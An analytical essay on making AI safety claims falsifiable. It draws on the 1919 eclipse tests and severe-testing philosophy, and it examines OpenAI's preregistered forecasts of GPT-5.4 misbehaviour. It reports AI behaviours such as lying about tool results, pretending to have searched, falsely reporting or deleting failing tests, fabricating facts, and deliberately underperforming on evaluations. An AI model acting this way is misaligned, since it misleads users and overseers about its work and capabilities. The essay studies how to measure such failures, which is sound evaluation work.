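The record suggests that Einstein's agreement with Mercury's motion was not easy to get. Norton describes how Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that motion in June 1913 from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43. Einstein kept the 1913 theory for two more years despite the bad result and gave it up only when other failures had accumulated. The 1915 theory gave the right figure, and the history counts against the suspicion that he went on revising until he hit a number he already knew.

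Testing a prediction also carries a risk of bias, as the physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out in a passage that Mayo quotes. A theorist who makes a prediction does not know the experimental result, but the experimenter usually knows the prediction. Dyson and Eddington knew that Einstein's figure was 1.75. The astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century could not have been biased towards Einstein's theory, because it did not yet exist.

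### Testing one consequence or the whole theory

A severe test of the deflection is not a severe test of general relativity. Roberts, in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, distinguishes six claims that the eclipse might be said to have tested. Each is stronger than the one before and needs further assumptions:

| Claim | What one must also rule out |
|---|---|
| The images of these stars shifted by the predicted amount | Faults in the plates and the measurements |
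| Light bent by 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge during this eclipse | A lens-like cloud somewhere else on the light's path |
| Light always bends by that amount there | An unusual event in the Sun that day |
| The Sun's gravity causes the bending | Other causes near the Sun, such as gas |
| General relativity is right about light and gravity everywhere | Laws that agree with it near the Sun and differ elsewhere |
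| General relativity is true | Any rival theory that gives the same result |

Roberts argues that if every assumption also needs its own severe test, only the first claim can pass. He adds that Newton's theory passed one test after another for two centuries, but general relativity implies nearly the same results for all of them. By Mayo's definition, none of those tests severely tested Newton's theory as a whole, although nobody at the time could have known it.

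Mayo accepts that the eclipse supported only a small piece of general relativity. In *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* she says one merit of her account is that it would have stopped physicists from accepting the whole theory in 1919. From about 1960, physicists built dozens of rival theories that agreed with all the existing results, and looked for places where the predictions differed. One of the most promising, the Brans–Dicke theory, predicted that the Earth and the Moon fall at different rates, while general relativity predicted that they fall at the same rate. Between 1969 and 1975 physicists timed signals to the Moon and back and found no difference in the rates, which supported another piece of general relativity.

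The philosopher Alan Chalmers finds this too strict. He argues that when a theory gets many unconnected results right, it would be an amazing coincidence if the theory were false, and that scientists accept all of it. Mayo (2010), in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, replies that Newton's theory had such a record. Physicists kept only the part that had passed its tests, which covers motions where relativistic effects are too small to notice.

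Mayo's caution seems right for safety claims. If an AI model refuses to help with one kind of weapon in one set of tests, its developer has evidence about that behaviour in those conditions, but "the model is safe" is a much broader claim.

### Rivals that nobody has considered

Mayo's second condition concerns what would happen if a claim were false, and a claim can be false in many ways. The Príncipe photographs favour Einstein's theory by about 4 to 1 over the half deflection and by about 670 to 1 over no deflection. They do not favour it over another theory that also predicts 1.75. John Earman objected that physicists in 1919 could not be confident that no unexplored theory made the same prediction.

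The extreme form of the objection is too easy to make, because anyone can define a rival as whatever agrees with all the results so far. Mayo calls this a "rigged" hypothesis and points out that anyone who took such rivals seriously could never accept any claim, even a true one.

But some unexplored rivals deserve to be taken more seriously. Roberts imagines a field that affects falling bodies but happens to be too weak to notice in our part of the universe. A Bayesian can give such ideas a low probability and carry on, much as working physicists do. Mayo can't do this because she does not assign probabilities to hypotheses.

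Roberts suggests stating severity relative to a list of background assumptions. To stop people from choosing whatever assumptions suit them, he would favour assumptions that could themselves be shown to be wrong, for instance because they allow several independent measurements of one quantity. If the measurements disagree, at least one assumption on the list is wrong. Physicists have measured the deflection of light in several ways, for example, and the results agree. An AI developer could also publish such a list and say how it had checked each assumption.

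### Why rely on a claim that has survived?

The most serious weakness in Popper's account appears when people need to act on a prediction, as they often do. The philosopher Wesley Salmon made this objection in 1981, and Norton illustrates it with climate science. Governments that cut emissions because of a forecast need some reason to believe it, but Popper can tell them only that nobody has refuted the theory behind it yet. Mayo and Spanos agree that, for Popper, a high degree of corroboration is at most a report of past performance and doesn't justify relying on the theory in future.

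To justify releasing a new AI model, a company needs to show that its safety claim is reliable enough, not just that the claim has a better record than the alternatives. A follower of Popper might reply that anyone who must act has to use some theory, and that the best-tested one is the sensible choice. This is a fair answer for someone who has to choose, but the company can withhold the model.

Mayo argues that if a test would very probably have exposed a fault and did not, there is a positive reason to think the fault is absent. To extend this conclusion to the future, one has to assume that the test conditions will continue to hold. Mayo gives the example of well-designed studies of how high-level exposure to radioactive materials affects blood vessels. They support a conclusion about anyone "similarly exposed", because researchers can check whether the exposure is similar. This wouldn't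 satisfy Hume, since any such check also relies on past experience, but a decision-maker would know what to check.

Bayesians assign a claim a probability, which a company can weigh against the harm that would follow if the claim were false. A 1 per cent chance of error may be acceptable for a model that writes advertisements and unacceptable for one that might help someone build a weapon. But the probability after a test depends partly on the probability assigned before it. Suppose that before the eclipse one person gave Einstein's theory a 10 per cent chance of being right and another gave it 50 per cent. The Príncipe plates would have raised those figures to about 30 and 79 per cent, which are still far apart. A likelihood ratio of 130, the figure for the 4-inch telescope with a moderate allowance for systematic error, would have raised them to about 94 and 99 per cent. So when a test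 is weak, the decision to release a model depends largely on what people believed before they ran the test.

Norton thinks Hume's problem arises only because philosophers look for one universal rule to justify every inference from past to future. In his view, particular facts about each subject justify the inferences we make about it. For example, the Sun's mass hardly changes from year to year, so astronomers in 1922 could expect the same deflection measured in 1919. Someone who relies on a safety test after release needs a similar fact about the AI system, such as that the public will use it much as the testers did.

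## How can a claim that an AI system is safe be written so that it can fail?

A developer who says "the model is safe" has not ruled out any specific outcome. If a user is harmed, the developer can reply that no product is perfectly safe, that the user ignored the instructions, or that the fault was in an older version. Einstein could not make similar excuses in 1919, because he had predicted a specific figure for how much the Sun would bend starlight.

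Outsiders often can't check published safety claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outside team that found no increase in weapons risk "above threshold". Developers almost never publish the procedure behind such a finding or the reason for the threshold, so readers can't judge how hard the test was to pass. The paper separates descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a test, from normative ones, such as the claim that the model is safe enough to release. Developers tend to disclose least about the normative claims, which matter most.

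### Rewriting "the model is safe"

Suppose an AI coding assistant writes and tests software. (The product and its numbers are imaginary.) One possible harm is that it tells a user the code has passed its tests when the code failed them or the assistant never ran them. The user may then release faulty software.

The claim "The assistant never falsely reports that tests have passed" specifies the harm, and a single false report would refute it. But a false report is almost certain among millions of sessions, so the developer would be making a claim it expects to be false. A better claim would state a rate of false reports, such as 20 sessions in 10,000.

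The developer also has to say which sessions count, since the assistant may do well on short exercises and badly on customers' large, untidy projects. It has to give the exact version of the assistant because, as Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, providers may change how a model behaves without changing its name. Someone must decide which reports are false, and if this grader is another AI model, the developer has to keep its version and instructions the same, since changing either could change the count. The claim also needs an end date, because otherwise the developer could answer any bad month by asking for more data.

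The complete claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Imaginary example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, as released on 4 March |
| Use | Paying customers' sessions in the company's coding tool |
| Harm | The assistant reports that tests passed when they failed or never ran |
| Rate | At most 20 sessions in 10,000 |
| Period | The first 30 days after release |
| Measurement | 50,000 sessions, chosen at random |
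| Grader | A named model version with published instructions; two engineers confirm each session it flags |
| Result that refutes the claim | 122 or more false reports |
| Result that supports the claim | 82 or fewer |
| Developer's forecast | 12 in 10,000, or 60 false reports |
| Baseline to beat | The previous version's rate of 18 in 10,000, or 90 false reports |

At a rate of exactly 20 in 10,000, the sample would contain 100 false reports on average. If the sessions are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval around a count x runs from roughly x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. The whole interval lies above 100 if x is 122 or more, and below 100 if x is 82 or less. A count from 83 to 121 is inconclusive, and the developer should say so in advance, because it will otherwise be tempted to treat a count such as 95 as a pass.

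The baseline tests whether the developer's forecast was better than assuming that nothing had changed since the last version. Suppose the count is 80. The assistant has stayed within its limit, but 80 is closer to the baseline of 90 than to the developer's forecast of 60, so the baseline was the better forecast. Simple baselines can be hard to beat. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), researchers asked AI models to forecast the progress of training runs. Across all the sources of data, no model improved on the assumption that the latest score would stay the same.

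The developer can write such a claim before release, but customers' sessions take place only afterwards. Until then, the developer can test the claim only on an approximation of those sessions, as OpenAI did in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

### Four kinds of claim

The coding example concerns a common misbehaviour, which testers can count. Other safety claims fail in other ways:

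| Claim | What would refute it | How a weak test could miss this |
|---|---|---|
| A misbehaviour is no more common than a stated rate | A count clearly above that rate | The grader overlooks cases |
| The model is no worse than an earlier one | A clearly higher rate on the same tasks | The sample is small or the margin generous |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Anyone getting the model to show it | The testers give up too soon |
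| The model has no unknown failure | One new failure | The testers look only for familiar problems |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of the second kind. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. No one knows the correct scores, so the researchers compared how often each pair of reviewers was inconsistent. On 200 made-up bids, the rate was 2.8 per cent for a person and the AI, and 3.0 per cent for two people. The researchers concluded that a person and the AI were at least as reliable as two people.

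If each bid counts simply as consistent or inconsistent, the difference of 0.2 per cent is less than half a bid out of 200. The researchers also set an acceptance limit of 5 per cent. A result of 4 per cent would have met that limit even though it was worse than two people. A developer has to say before the test which of these standards will decide the result.

When a developer claims that a capability is absent, a bad test result may not refute the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, gives a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60 per cent very likely lacks expert skill. If the model scores 60 per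 cent or more, the developer loses that evidence of safety, but the score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer would need to run more tests.

Finding one new failure would refute the claim that no unknown failure exists. But no test covers anywhere near every possible use, so passing a test is very weak evidence for that claim, especially when the harm would be rare. The developer can instead make a narrower claim about what a search will find, for instance that three outside teams with 200 hours each will find no new way around the model's safeguards.

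Developers can also narrow any of these claims. Lee and colleagues give the example of a claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. This is easier to test than a claim of safety in general, but a failure outside those limits no longer counts against it. The developer should therefore have to show that people will use the system within the limits.

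### Forecasting tests that nobody has run

Users got around GPT-4's safeguards soon after its release, although evaluators had put extensive effort into testing it. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests finding out whether developers understand their models well enough to forecast what they will do in new situations. He calls this a prediction evaluation, and imagines a regulator running one before approving a model:

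1. The developer submits the model and the results of its initial tests.
2. The regulator prepares further tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. If the initial tests covered some chemical weapons, the new ones might cover others.
3. The developer receives a description of the new tests, but works in a monitored environment where it can't run them.
4. It forecasts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task.
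5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator scores the forecasts.

The regulator could make the exercise harder by giving only a general description of the new tests, or by limiting the developer's time and computing power. Chan warns that if the limits are too strict, even someone who understands the model well will forecast badly.

Chan suggests that accuracy near 50 per cent would indicate poor understanding, but that works only if about half the correct answers are yes. If a model fails 95 tasks out of 100, anyone who predicts "no" every time will score 95 per cent. Chan's other standard avoids this problem by comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. The control group could also answer "no" every time, so the developer would have to score above 95 per cent to beat them.

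Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating one. But if the regulator penalises only underestimates, developers will protect themselves by forecasting danger in every case. Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, and penalising consistent overestimates.

Chan doubts whether this is worth the effort. A developer who is unsure how the model will behave could run more tests. If the model behaves safely in all of them, the developer might be justified in trusting it, even if some results were surprising. It may also be that nobody forecasts such tests well, in which case there would be little point in scoring each company. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) gives some support to this worry. Language models that saw only descriptions of benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, had difficulty forecasting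 exact scores, though they gave useful indications of which benchmarks would be harder.

Chan's objection is strong if forecasting takes money away from testing. But scoring the forecasts requires running the further tests anyway, and a developer that already plans to run them can write down its expectations first at very little cost. If the results keep surprising the developer, it learns that its understanding doesn't extend far beyond the cases it has already seen. A regulator's version, with hidden tests and a monitored room, would cost much more and is harder to justify until small trials show that forecasting skill varies between developers.

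### Safety cases and their assumptions

A decision to release a model usually depends on more than one test. A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI and reports that six industries in Britain already use it.

To write a safety claim that can fail, a developer can first describe the system, its setting and how long it will operate. The developer then replaces "the system won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's server. Finally, the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during that time is below an agreed limit, for example 0.1 per cent.

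One way to make a safety claim testable is to argue that the model is incapable of causing a particular harm. Experts list the ways someone could use the model to cause that harm, and design "proxy tasks" that stand in for the dangerous ones. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them, the developer concludes that it would also fail the dangerous tasks.

This conclusion depends on auxiliary assumptions, much as the eclipse result depended on the mirror. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. It discusses three assumptions for existing models. Each can be written as a claim that can fail separately, and the claims in the second column are illustrations.

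| Assumption | A claim that could fail |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause the harm | Three outside experts, working separately for two weeks, will find no way that is missing from the list |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task | No model that fails the proxy tasks will succeed at a harmless task with the same steps as the dangerous one |
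| Evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do | A second team with twice the time will not raise its score by more than 5 percentage points |

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions where the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can study what people are likely to try. They see no clear way to do so where an AI system might act on its own, because it might find a method no human has considered or deliberately do badly in the tests. Forecasts about future models need more assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous capability does. They argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption, because there is no method for predicting how long the gap will be.

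Doubts about separate assumptions also accumulate. If a safety case depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

Splitting up the argument makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Suppose the second team raises the model's score by 15 points. The developer may want to object that no real user would try so hard, but it has already agreed that a 5-point rise would count against its claim. Published safety cases are rarely this definite. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was "no worse than" another without setting a threshold or saying how strong the evidence was for the other system's safety. At most 10 per cent of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

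### Preregistration

Preregistering a test means fixing the prediction, measurement and analysis in writing before seeing the results. Vaccaro describes how psychologists and other social scientists adopted the practice after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a large project published in 2015, researchers repeated earlier studies. Statistically significant results had been reported in 97 per cent of the original studies, but appeared in only 36 per cent of the repetitions.

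Much of the trouble came from the freedom researchers had in analysing and reporting their data, rather than from fraud. They could keep changing which participants to exclude or when to stop collecting data until a significant result appeared, which is known as p-hacking. They could also present a hypothesis they had thought of afterwards as the one they had set out to test, or leave out measurements that didn't support their hypothesis. If there is a dated plan, readers can compare the report with it.

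Tests of AI models are even more exposed to this, because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Suppose a test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer who tries 20 independent versions of the test on that model and reports only the best result has a 64 per cent chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for a number just seen to influence an estimate. An experimenter could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect, depending on the model, the wording and the treatment of extreme answers.

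Vaccaro's template for AI experiments covers the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the grader and its instructions, how to treat refusals, and the rule for interpreting the result. It also covers how many prompts the researchers tried beforehand. Someone who tried fifteen may have registered the one that happened to give the answer they wanted.

A registered plan is useful even when researchers depart from it. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether language models leave out important medical information. Its registered plan was to exclude empty answers, but the main analysis scored GPT-5.2's empty answers for harmful omission. The paper reports this change and shows that, under the original rule, the hypothesis held for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2.

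Other studies have made it harder to depart from the plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, pass marks and scoring programs in advance, and its software stopped if a provider returned a different model version. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its method on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released later, so the method could not have been adjusted to suit them.

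*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Secrecy is a weak reason to skip it, since McCaslin and colleagues would let developers register their criteria privately with a credible third party. In their hypothetical example, a developer tells British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

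A preregistered prediction can still carry little risk of failing. The maker of the coding assistant could register the claim that false reports will occur in fewer than half of all sessions, and would learn almost nothing if the claim passed.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

A developer who makes a claim precise enough to test may replace the harm people care about with something easier to count. The coding assistant, for example, could meet its limit by deleting any test that the code fails. Its reports that the tests had passed would then be true, but users would still release faulty software.

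Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a way to detect one form of this problem. An algorithm has discriminant validity if it predicts what its makers intended better than it predicts something it should not predict. Coston's example is a model that uses test scores and college grades to predict success at law school. Nobody can observe success directly, so Coston uses three substitutes: first-year marks, final marks and passing the bar exam. Coston then asks whether the model's scores predict these better than they predict an applicant's race.

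The test assumes that the model predicts race at least as well unless the data show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety claim should. Coston sets the chance of wrongly passing a bad model at 5 per cent. A model that doesn't pass has not been proved invalid, because the sample may have been too small.

The law-school model passed the test for gender but not for race. For 91 per cent of applicants, race was the outcome it predicted best. A version trained to remove information about race didn't pass either.

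The 91 per cent figure is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because about 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. Coston tries to remove the effect of such imbalances by converting the model's scores into a separate set of probabilities for each outcome, but the effect remains. If the scores contained no information, the conversion would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, and the average penalty for error (on the logarithmic scale that Coston uses) would be about 0.25. For whether first-year marks were above or below the median, where both outcomes are equally likely, the penalty would be 0.69. Race would therefore look like the best-predicted outcome for nearly everyone.

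Another of Coston's figures avoids this problem. In a random pair of one white and one non-white applicant, the original model gives the white applicant the higher score 89 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure is 63 per cent for first-year marks and 76 per cent for the bar exam. So the concern about the original model stands, but the version trained to ignore race may have failed the test only because the data are imbalanced.

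Coston presents the test as a necessary but not sufficient check. It applies only to algorithms that give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so it can't test a chatbot directly, but it could test a grader that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Developers could compare how well the grader's estimates predict experts' judgements of harm with how well they predict the presence of alarming words such as "poison". To avoid the imbalance in the law-school data, they could choose answers so that half are harmful and half contain such words, with plenty of harmless answers that mention poison and harmful ones that don't.

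## What happened when a developer forecast misbehaviour before a release?

In March 2026, OpenAI recorded how often it expected a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, to misbehave in ChatGPT. After releasing the model, OpenAI measured how often it actually misbehaved. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecasts anticipated some large changes, but on average were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, GPT-5.2.

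### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. It relies on people asking a new model much the same things as they asked the old one, and it has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed names and other identifying details. They cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
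2. The new model writes the next reply, which the user never sees.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, a grader with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

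If the grader flags 40 of 200,000 new replies for harassment, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

Many safety tests use prompts that developers chose for their difficulty, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 21 per cent of OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts, but the grader flagged only about 0.06 per cent of its replies to real users. Replayed conversations contain easy and difficult requests in the same proportions as real use, and the models rarely recognised them as tests.

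The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect. Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception.

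### Three hypotheses about GPT-5.4

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that every rate stays as it was for GPT-5.2 | No support (p = 0.66) |
| The forecasts are more accurate than estimates based on difficult prompts | Narrow support (p = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies | The audit found none |

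(Misaligned behaviour goes against what the user or developer wants. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the forecasts if they were really no better than the alternative.)

To compare two forecasts, the researchers gave each one a penalty. If f is the forecast rate and r the rate they later observed, then

penalty = −r ln f − (1 − r) ln(1 − f)

The penalty is smallest when f equals r. The difference between two forecasts' penalties is the log of their likelihood ratio, averaged over the replies, so the researchers were in effect testing which forecast made the observed counts more probable.

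Under this rule, a mistake about a common misbehaviour usually counts for more than one about a rare misbehaviour. The forecasts did worse on average than the assumption of no change, and fabricated facts alone accounted for more than the whole gap. Without that category the forecasts would have done better than the assumption, but another category, lying about tools, had helped them by almost as much as fabricated facts had hurt them. OpenAI failed to show what it had set out to show, but so few categories decided the outcome that the result doesn't show the method is useless.

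The second hypothesis covered only nine categories of forbidden content because OpenAI had suitable difficult prompts only for those. These prompts come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. The researchers converted the test scores into expected rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. They then compared the two methods' penalties. If the methods were equally accurate, each of the nine differences would be as likely to favour one as the other, giving 2⁹, or 512, equally likely patterns. A p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of the 512 patterns favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did.

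For the third hypothesis, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.00286 per cent would appear 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, so the chance of missing any of them through bad luck in sampling was at most 5 per cent.

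That calculation doesn't show that the audit detects misbehaviour in the material it examines. The evidence that it does is a single case called calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed this before release, but they already knew about the problem when they ran it.

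### The assumption that nothing will change

Someone without the simulation would most naturally expect GPT-5.4 to behave like GPT-5.2, so a forecast was risky only if it departed from the old rate. The forecasts differed a great deal in how far they did so. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 (no change) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
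| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for graphic violence was almost identical to the old rate. Even a perfect match would not have been evidence for the simulation, because anyone who knew the old rate could have made the same forecast. But the researchers also made a risky prediction that turned out to be nearly exact. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the results of its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

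Other risky forecasts failed. The researchers expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, but it tripled. Their forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. They also expected the rate of fabricated facts to fall by half, but it rose by a fifth.

Across the study's 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

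OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change also gives a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The second hypothesis was easy to satisfy. In the nine categories it covered, the published penalties show that assuming no change beat the difficult prompts by nearly as much as the simulation did. OpenAI uses those prompts when deciding whether to launch a model. They may still be good for finding weaknesses, but they poorly predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ordinary use.

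### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers looked at 13 cases across three releases in which the real rate for a category of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent), while the difficult prompts got it right in 7 (54 per cent). With the deception categories included, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

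This is useful evidence, since the no-change assumption can't predict a direction. But the gap between 92 and 54 per cent overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where no model had given an unacceptable answer, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Only 4 of the original 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, and the others came from the retrospective forecasts.

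A developer also can't pick out these cases in advance, because the researchers selected them by what happened after release. Before release, it doesn't know which of its 20 forecasts concern large changes. The same selection helps the simulation in the comparison of exact rates, because the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in any category that changed by that much. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 such categories and in only 3 of the other 9.

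OpenAI's announcement compares the forecasts with the baselines only in categories that changed this much. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92 per cent figure but did not mention the no-change assumption. Readers of either account would not have learned that the first of the three hypotheses had failed.

### Tracing the errors to the simulation

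There are two obvious ways for such a forecast to go wrong. People may ask the new model for different things, or the simulation may not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. The researchers separated these auxiliary assumptions with two further comparisons:

- They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with the real rate. The model and the users' messages came from the same deployment, so any gap beyond chance pointed to the simulated environment.
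- They compared GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's old conversations with its replies in its own. The environment was the same in both, so a gap pointed to a change in the conversations.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model on different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, and they say they have since fixed this. They also concluded that more recent conversations would probably have improved the forecasts.

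The first comparison tested the instrument separately from the prediction, as Eddington's check photographs did on Príncipe. But it explains OpenAI's forecasting errors only after the fact. The company needed a new set of forecasts and a new count to show that the repair worked.

Occasional large errors also make the other forecasts harder to use. As OpenAI acknowledges, a developer who sees a large predicted increase can't tell whether the model has become worse or the simulation has gone wrong.

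Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. An AI model working as a coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each one can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. The researchers therefore used a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, and used another model to try to distinguish the real record from the simulated one. At first it mistook the simulation for the real record 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

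### What OpenAI fixed before the release

The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 are not the ones that OpenAI registered before releasing it. The company registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the release the researchers made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. They say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes, one in the estimates from difficult prompts and one in the old rate for fabricated facts, which someone had copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the results at each stage:

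| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 20 April forecasts with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI made before release beat neither alternative at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The narrow success against the difficult prompts depends on the later version of the simulation and on a correction the researchers made after seeing the outcomes. They write that nobody should call this success confirmatory.

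The new forecasts still have some value as evidence. The researchers kept the hypotheses, the categories and the scoring rule when they changed the simulation, and if they hadn't seen the counts, they could not have adjusted the forecasts to match. But the public had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks by then, and a team inside the company could have had some idea of how it was behaving. A regulator who had to decide in early March would have had only the first set of forecasts. Readers can see all this because the researchers, to their credit, published a correction that turned an encouraging result against the no-change assumption into a plain failure.

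OpenAI also did the grading, using an earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, to label both the simulated replies and the real ones. If the grader misses a certain kind of harassment, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast can look accurate while the true rate is much higher. The study therefore tested how well OpenAI could predict its grader's count, which measures harm well only if the grader is reliable.

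OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, describes two cases where such labels were wrong. In the test with difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 scored worse on hate because users had asked it to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's rules allow. The company also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had led to false reports of fabricated facts, the category that counted most against the first hypothesis.

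The conversations came from only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The sample excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, as well as business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. It also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and outside software that uses the models directly. People may well behave differently in temporary chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in their history, and the study didn't measure how often the model misbehaved there. Because the new model wrote only one reply in each conversation, the simulation couldn't show how a user would have responded to it.

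### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its compilers gave people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish them. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

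The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. Researchers could still use them to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's written reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could have been due to chance.

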